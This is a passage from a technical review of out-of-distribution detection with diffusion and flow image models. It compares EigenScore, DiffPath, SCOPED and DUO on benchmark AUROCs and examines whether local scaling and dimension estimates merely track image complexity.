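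Shoushtari and colleagues call EigenScore unsupervised, but they chose its noise levels separately for each pair of datasets, using a validation set that included 500 OOD images. They used only level 100 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but levels 450 and 500 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where higher levels mean more noise.

With the same five levels (100 to 300) for every pair, the average AUROC fell to 0.834, only 0.017 above DDPM-OOD. More than half of the drop came from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.448. Using ten levels instead of five raised the AUROC for that pair to 0.589 but lowered the overall average to 0.808. No single set of levels suited every pair, and a user without OOD images could not have known which to choose.

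EigenScore's claimed improvement over the best baseline fell from up to 5% in the 2025 version to up to 2% in the abstract of the conference version (Shoushtari et al., 2026). *DUO* lists an average of 0.838 for EigenScore, 0.021 above DDPM-OOD, which matches the smaller claim. The two papers share an author and most of their baseline figures, so this is not an independent replication.

Shoushtari and colleagues explain the weaker results at high noise with a lemma stating that every eigenvalue approaches the noise variance. The lemma cannot hold for data with finite variance. If the data are Gaussian with variance 1 and the noise has variance 100, the remaining variance is 0.99, whereas the lemma predicts about 100. *DUO* derives the correct limit for mixtures of Gaussians, in which the covariance approaches that of the training data for every input. Either limit removes the contrast between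 in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, so the practical conclusion is the same.

### Why OOD images need not have larger eigenvalues

The theoretical argument for a fixed direction is that a denoiser has a larger average error on OOD images and that this error equals the average remaining variance, but both parts have gaps.

The inequality that Shoushtari and colleagues prove compares two denoisers on the same images. For example, an ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 cannot restore house numbers better than an ideal denoiser for house numbers. A detector, however, compares one denoiser's results on two sets of images. *DUO* derives the relevant difference:

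error on OOD images − error on familiar images = a − b + m

Here a is the error of an ideal OOD-image denoiser on OOD images, b is the error of an ideal familiar-image denoiser on familiar images, and m is the extra error from using the familiar-image denoiser on OOD images. m is never negative, but a can be so much smaller than b that the familiar-image denoiser still has a lower error on OOD images than on familiar ones. For example, if a = 3, b = 10 and m = 3, its error is 6 on OOD images and 10 on familiar ones.

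House numbers are a real example of this. In trained denoisers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty offset only 18 to 51% of the advantage house numbers got from being easy to denoise. As a result, reconstruction error alone had AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122 in *DUO*'s tests.

The link between error and variance fails for a different reason. The two are equal on average only if the inputs come from the distribution the denoiser learned. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and +1, an input at 3 has almost no remaining variance, but the ideal denoiser moves it to 1, an error of 2.

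*DUO* proves that the remaining variance is higher for OOD data in one arrangement, where familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and OOD data lie halfway between them. This is a higher-dimensional version of the midpoint between −1 and +1. The theorem does not cover data beyond the sheets, just as the input at 3 lies beyond +1.

### DiffPath

Training a denoiser for every dataset is expensive. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, propose DiffPath, which uses one pre-trained model for all of them. It runs the deterministic DDIM process in reverse, from image to noise, and records the network's noise estimate ε at each step. Two statistics summarise the path:

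rate of change = √(sum of |ε|² over the steps)

curvature = √(sum of |dε/dt|² over the steps)

One version, DiffPath-1D, uses curvature alone, while DiffPath-6D combines both kinds of measurement in six numbers.

Their theorem implies that these statistics differ between datasets, but not which dataset has the higher values. They therefore fit a probability density to the values for training images and flag any image whose values are improbably high or low. This method needs no OOD images.

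A model trained on ImageNet gave an AUROC of 0.856 with the rate of change and 0.965 with curvature for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Shoushtari and colleagues obtained only 0.729 for this pair when they ran DiffPath with a model trained on CelebA. In their tests, DiffPath averaged 0.784 over the 12 pairs but scored only 0.328 for SVHN against CelebA, where EigenScore and DDPM-OOD were almost perfect.

DiffPath also separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 0.993, but CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with only 0.554. All three contain photographs of everyday objects, so the gap in AUROC probably comes from low-level image properties. Resizing is one possible cause, because TinyImageNet images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and CIFAR images did not.

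The connection to local scaling is loose. Curvature depends on the Jacobian, but only on how the noise estimate changes along the path. (Heng and colleagues describe their calculation as leaving out the Jacobian terms. But they subtract noise estimates taken at successive points on the path, so the difference includes them.)

The motivating example for path statistics shows that they can distinguish datasets that local scaling cannot. For Gaussian data with mean a and variance 1 in every direction, both path statistics are proportional to the length of a, so they differ between datasets whose means are at distances 1 and 5 from the origin. Local scaling is 0 for both datasets because the map from data to noise only shifts each point. The path statistics cannot distinguish datasets with means 5 and −5, because these means have the same length.

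*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), by another group, reports that DiffPath-6D had marginally higher AUROCs on scientific data than the paper's own detector. No suitable pre-trained model existed for these data, so the group had to train new models, which removed DiffPath's main practical advantage.

### Score curvature and related methods

*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the trace of the score's Jacobian with the squared length of the score, the same two quantities FLIPD uses to estimate local dimension. To reduce computation, SCOPED estimates the trace by multiplying the Jacobian by a random vector and taking the dot product of the result with that vector, which equals the trace on average. In the simplest case, this requires one run of the network and one Jacobian-vector product. Like DiffPath, SCOPED uses a single diffusion model and fits a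 density to the values it computes for familiar images, so it does not assume that unfamiliar images will have higher or lower values.

Barkley describes SCOPED as nearly as accurate as the strongest diffusion-based detectors. In *DUO*'s comparison, SCOPED averaged 0.756, below DDPM-OOD's 0.817. The method in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025), which analyses score errors along denoising trajectories, averaged 0.810. *GEPC*, which tests whether a model's predictions stay consistent under flips, rotations and shifts of the image, averaged 0.784.

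### Sensitivity inside the network

The detector in *DUO* measures the response of an intermediate layer rather than that of the final output. It moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along 32 random directions, records how the layer's activations change, and computes sensitivity as the sum of the three largest squared singular values of the resulting matrix. The score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error, and high values indicate OOD images.

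Choosing the layer and the weight would normally require OOD images. *DUO* instead uses rotated and flipped copies of familiar images, and selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. It then selects the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, across familiar images. Choosing the layer and noise levels with real images from one additional OOD dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.920.

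Sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and reconstruction error alone 0.704. The table compares the complete detector with the others on six of the 12 pairs.

| Training data | Foreign data | EigenScore, tuned levels | EigenScore, fixed levels | DiffPath | SCOPED | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.475 | 0.446 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
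| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.724 | 0.582 | 0.870 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.887 | 0.821 | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.328 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.817 | 0.897 |

With 500 images in each group, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01, so EigenScore and DUO are indistinguishable on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the two methods that fit a density did much better than those that used a fixed direction.

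The gap between DUO and EigenScore was widest on larger images. With a denoiser trained on human faces, EigenScore detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.532, close to chance, while DUO had an AUROC of 0.999.

### Leading eigenvalues and the full spectrum

These benchmarks support the weaker claim that a denoiser's spectrum carries information about whether an image is OOD. They do not test the claim about local scaling and local rank, because none of the detectors uses either quantity as its score. The detectors also differentiate a denoiser or one of its layers, whereas Humayun and colleagues mostly measured Stable Diffusion's decoder.

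EigenScore and local scaling can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a denoiser has 3,072 singular values, which for an ideal denoiser are also its eigenvalues. At one input, three of them are 0.95 and the rest are 0.01. At another, three are 0.90 and the rest are 0.02. The three largest add up to 2.85 at the first input and 2.70 at the second, so EigenScore is higher at the first. Local scaling, a sum of logarithms, is more than 2,000 higher at the second, because doubling the 3,069 small values raises the sum far more than the decrease in the three large ones lowers it.

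The weaker directions seem to contribute little to detection. At fixed noise levels, EigenScore did slightly better with one eigenvalue than with three (0.840 against 0.834). *DUO*'s average fell from 0.897 to 0.862 when the sensitivity score included all 32 measured eigenvalues instead of the top three. Neither test used logarithms, which would give the weaker directions more influence.

The difference in sensitivity between familiar and OOD images also depends on the layer. At one noise level, *DUO* found that average sensitivity was higher for house numbers than for familiar images at the intermediate layers, but about equal or lower at the denoiser's output. One possible reason is that training constrains the output more tightly than its slope. In the example with two sheets, *DUO* shows that a denoiser can flatten its output halfway between them, where familiar images rarely fall, with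 almost no increase in its average error. Such flattening can make the output less sensitive to OOD inputs than to familiar ones.

*DUO* reports the nearest equivalent of local rank in these studies, measured at an intermediate layer of the CIFAR-10 denoiser. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which equals n if n directions respond equally strongly. OOD images had lower values, so their responses were concentrated in fewer directions. On the plane through Stable Diffusion's latents, by contrast, broken images had higher local rank. *DUO* gives no AUROC for this measurement and does not use it in the detector.

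## Image complexity as a rival explanation

House numbers and handwritten digits gave the clearest benchmark results for likelihood and local dimension, but they are also much plainer than the images the models were trained on. Local scaling and local rank may therefore measure how much fine detail an image has, and separate two datasets only when one is more detailed than the other. If so, a detector based on them would have little advantage over comparing the sizes of compressed image files.

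### Blurred and noisy photographs

Humayun and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. They encoded the corrupted photographs and measured the local scaling of Stable Diffusion's decoder. Local scaling fell when the corruption removed fine detail, as blurring does, or narrowed the range of colours, and rose when it added high-frequency artifacts, such as noise.

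This is what one would expect if local scaling measures detail. Humayun and colleagues conjecture instead that blurring moves a photograph towards the average of all images, while artifacts move it away. Brightening an already bright photograph could help decide between the two explanations, because it moves the photograph further from the average without adding detail.

Blur and noise shift local scaling in opposite directions, so a threshold on one side would miss one of them. A detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low values could catch severe cases of each. It might still miss a photograph that is both blurred and noisy, since the two shifts could cancel.

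### Plain and busy photographs

Undamaged photographs show the same pattern. Humayun and colleagues sorted their 20,000 encoded ImageNet photographs by local scaling. Those with low values tended to focus on the subject and have few background elements, while those with high values were more visually complex and looked more like outliers. Photographs with high local rank had finer background detail. All of these photographs come from ImageNet, which Humayun and colleagues treat as in-distribution, so a threshold on local scaling would flag some of them for having a busy background.

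They also tried to change local scaling directly by training a classifier to sort images into five levels of local scaling, then using its gradients to steer Stable Diffusion during denoising. Steering towards higher levels added background elements and reduced the focus on the subject, while steering towards lower levels did the opposite. These results do not establish that scaling controls complexity, because the classifier may have learned to recognise busy backgrounds as a sign of high scaling. Its gradients would then add busy backgrounds whether or not scaling itself had any effect.

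On the plane through the latents of a cat, a dog and a fox, described earlier, broken images had lower scaling but higher rank. This does not fit the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which scaling and rank both increase with detail and so should rise and fall together.

### Detail in generated images

Liang and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between local scaling and projected high-frequency energy (PHFE) for images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. The correlation averaged 0.836 for normal prompts and 0.824 for OOD prompts over ten random subsets of 500 images. They conclude that volume expansion produces visual detail "regardless of semantic validity".

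The near-equal correlations mean that local scaling tracks PHFE about as closely in OOD images as in normal ones, but the two groups could still differ in scaling. For example, adding 10 to the local scaling of every OOD image would not change the ranking within that group, and so would not affect the correlation, but it could make the groups easy to separate. Testing whether scaling contains information beyond PHFE would require comparing normal and OOD images with equal PHFE.

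PHFE is also an imperfect measure of an image's detail, because it describes how the image changes along the direction of greatest stretch, not the image itself. It grows with the square of the largest singular value, and local scaling includes the logarithm of that same value, so some of the correlation between PHFE and local scaling follows from their definitions.

Liang and colleagues measured detail in the images themselves, using the variance of the Laplacian filter's output. The median was 0.0120 for normal images and 0.0131 for OOD images, a difference of 9%, compared with 59% for PHFE. Local scaling separated the same kinds of prompts with an AUROC of about 0.80 in one direction, which would be surprising if local scaling measured only image detail.

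However, this variance depends mostly on the strongest edges. The 5% of pixels with the strongest filter response accounted for 53.0% of the total response in normal images and 49.3% in OOD images, so detail was spread more evenly across the OOD images. An image with faint texture everywhere can have the same variance as one with a few sharp edges, but it will usually compress to a larger file. The two groups may therefore have differed more in complexity than the variance suggests.

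### Correcting likelihood for file size

Image complexity was used earlier to explain likelihood, which in a flow includes local scaling. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained the flow Glow and PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, and computed the likelihood of images from 12 datasets. When the training data was CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest.

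They then simplified the noise in steps by averaging it over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then 4 by 4, and so on up to 32 by 32, which left a single colour. The likelihood rose at each step, although none of these images resembled the training data.

They measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed image, in bits per dimension. Its Pearson correlation with likelihood, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These figures pool all the datasets, including single-colour images and noise, and such extremes can make the correlation stronger than it is among ordinary photographs.

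Their correction subtracts the compressed size L from the negative log-likelihood, also in bits per dimension:

S = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S indicates an OOD image. Suppose a familiar photograph needs 2.2 bits per dimension under the model and 4.0 with the compressor, so its S is −1.8. A plain OOD image might need only 1.2 bits under the model, which makes it look more typical than the photograph, but 2.4 with the compressor. Its S is −1.2, which is higher than the photograph's, so the corrected score S ranks it as more likely to be OOD. The compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images, and S measures how much worse the trained model does than the compressor.

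The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The first three score columns use low likelihood, large compressed size and high S, respectively, as signs of an OOD image.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Compressed size alone | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
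| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | not reported | 0.618 | 0.514 |

Likelihood and compressed size give almost exactly the same result for house numbers. But images of traffic signs and faces have lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images even though they compress slightly better, so the model has learned something that file size does not capture.

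Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the images the model had trained on. As the last row shows, Glow's corrected score separated even new CIFAR-10 images from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.618, so part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably reflects overfitting. PixelCNN++ overfitted less, and its score barely separated CIFAR-100 from the training images. The AUROC also depends on the compressor. With SVHN as the test set, Glow's AUROC was 0.950 using the FLIF format but 0.787 using PNG.

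Kamkari and colleagues tested the correction on their own flows and found that it can make detection worse. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.063 to 0.835. But for a flow trained on SVHN, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 for CIFAR-10 images and from 0.996 to 0.639 for CelebA images. CIFAR-10 images have low likelihood under the SVHN flow, but they also have large compressed sizes, and subtracting those sizes removes much of the difference between them and SVHN images.

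Diffusion models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces it to the parts of the likelihood that come from low noise levels and proposes its own complexity-corrected ratio. When Kamkari and colleagues adapted this ratio to their diffusion models, it reached 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.326 with the datasets swapped. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between likelihood and PNG file size, and shows that high-density samples from Stable Diffusion 2.1 have much less detail than regular ones.

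### Dimension estimates and file size

Researchers who estimate local dimension usually take a correlation with file size as a good sign. The true dimension of a photograph is unknown, but an image that can vary in more independent ways should take more bits to describe, so file size serves as a check. *Energy Matching* (2025), for example, presents a stronger correlation with PNG size as evidence of a better estimator.

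FLIPD does well by this standard. Kamkari and colleagues report Spearman correlations with PNG size of 0.837 on MNIST, 0.883 on FashionMNIST, 0.819 on CIFAR-10 and 0.876 on SVHN. They add that a perfect estimator need not have a correlation of 1.

Their evidence for Stable Diffusion v1.5 is a visual ranking of 1,600 images from the model's training collection. When sorted by FLIPD, the least complex images clustered at one end and the most complex at the other. Compared with PNG size, FLIPD seemed to depend more on what the picture contained and less on details such as colouring. Yeats and colleagues found that FLIPD was highly correlated with the denoising loss of Stable Diffusion 2, so images with high estimated dimension also tend to be those the model denoises least accurately.

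The same correlation confounds detection. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) uses low dimension to find generated images that copy training images. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, it estimates dimension by the rank of the generator's Jacobian, so this is one of the closest tests of local rank. Memorised images generally had lower rank than other generated images, but the two groups overlapped because images with simple backgrounds and textures can have low rank without being copies. In Stable Diffusion, optimising prompts for high FLIPD sometimes produced chaotic textures with artificially high dimension estimates.

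### Complexity as part of the training distribution

But complexity can also be a legitimate sign that an image is out of distribution. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles learns how detailed such photographs usually are, so an image with far less detail is unusual for that model. Kamkari and colleagues' dual rule relies on this, using dimension to detect images that are too simple and likelihood to detect those that are too complex.

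This supports using complexity, but does not show that measuring it requires a generative model. Flagging images that compress to small files would give an AUROC of 0.923 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Serrà and colleagues' test, close to the 0.936 of the dual rule with a flow.

When the datasets are swapped, a score that depends only on the image would fall from 0.936 to 0.064, and the flow's dimension estimates fell to 0.014. On this pair of datasets, the estimates therefore behaved much like a property of the images. The remaining difference does not help the detector, because after training on SVHN, low dimension was an even worse sign of out-of-distribution images than an image-only score would have been.

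Work on memorisation provides better evidence that dimension reflects the model. In Osada's comparison, memorised and other generated images had similar PNG complexity, yet the estimated dimension separated them almost perfectly. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* reports that a diffusion model's near-copies of training images had lower dimension than its non-memorised images, although the training images they imitated had dimensions comparable to those of other training images. File size alone would not explain either result. But both results concern memorisation, and a measure that detects memorised images may not detect unfamiliar ones.

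### A matched-complexity test

An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the difference in complexity:

1. Choose a familiar and a foreign dataset, and give both the same resolution and the same history of resizing and compression.
2. Pair each foreign image with a familiar one of nearly equal compressed size. Match their power spectra too, so that both have the same balance of coarse and fine variation.
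3. Check that compressed size alone now has an AUROC of about 0.5, and that the spread of sizes is the same in both groups.
4. Decide in advance whether high or low values indicate an OOD image, then compute the AUROCs of local scaling and local rank.
5. Repeat with a model trained on the other dataset.

If scaling and rank measure only image detail, their AUROCs should fall to about 0.5. AUROCs well above 0.5 with both models would show that scaling and rank also reflect what each model has learned.

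Osada's comparison comes closest to this design, but it tests memorisation. Liang and colleagues used images with similar amounts of high-frequency detail by one measure, but did not match them individually. In the corruption experiment, the amount of detail was the variable being changed.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are roughly matched in complexity without any selection, since compressed size alone gives an AUROC of 0.483. On this pair, the dual rule did little better than chance. EigenScore beat chance whichever of the two datasets its denoiser was trained on. Complexity can't easily explain that result, but EigenScore measures neither local scaling nor local rank. Serrà and colleagues point out that the datasets also share some kinds of animals and vehicles, so a low AUROC here may partly reflect how hard they are to tell apart.

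An easier version would be to turn in-distribution photographs upside down. This leaves the power spectrum unchanged and should barely affect the compressed size, but an upside-down face is out of distribution for a model trained only on upright ones.

### Unusual content with ordinary texture

The rival explanation matters most for images that are unusual only in their content. A hand with six fingers has the same skin texture as a hand with five, and a mirrored chest X-ray, with the heart on the wrong side, has the same detail as the original. If local scaling and local rank measure texture, they should miss both.

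Even if local scaling responds to the content, ordinary variation in the background could hide the response. Suppose an extra finger raises local scaling by 5, while differences in background give it a standard deviation of 20 across ordinary photographs. If the values follow bell curves, the AUROC is only 0.57. Comparing each image with a normal version that has the same background would make the effect much easier to see, but someone checking a single photograph has no such version.

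Measuring at a higher noise level might help, because noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes. Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD's correlation with PNG size fell as they raised the noise level, while the images with the lowest estimates still looked simpler than those with the highest. They suggest that FLIPD then reflects coarser, more semantic complexity. That could make FLIPD less sensitive to a busy background, but it might still fail to detect a hand with six fingers, which is hardly more complex than a hand with five.
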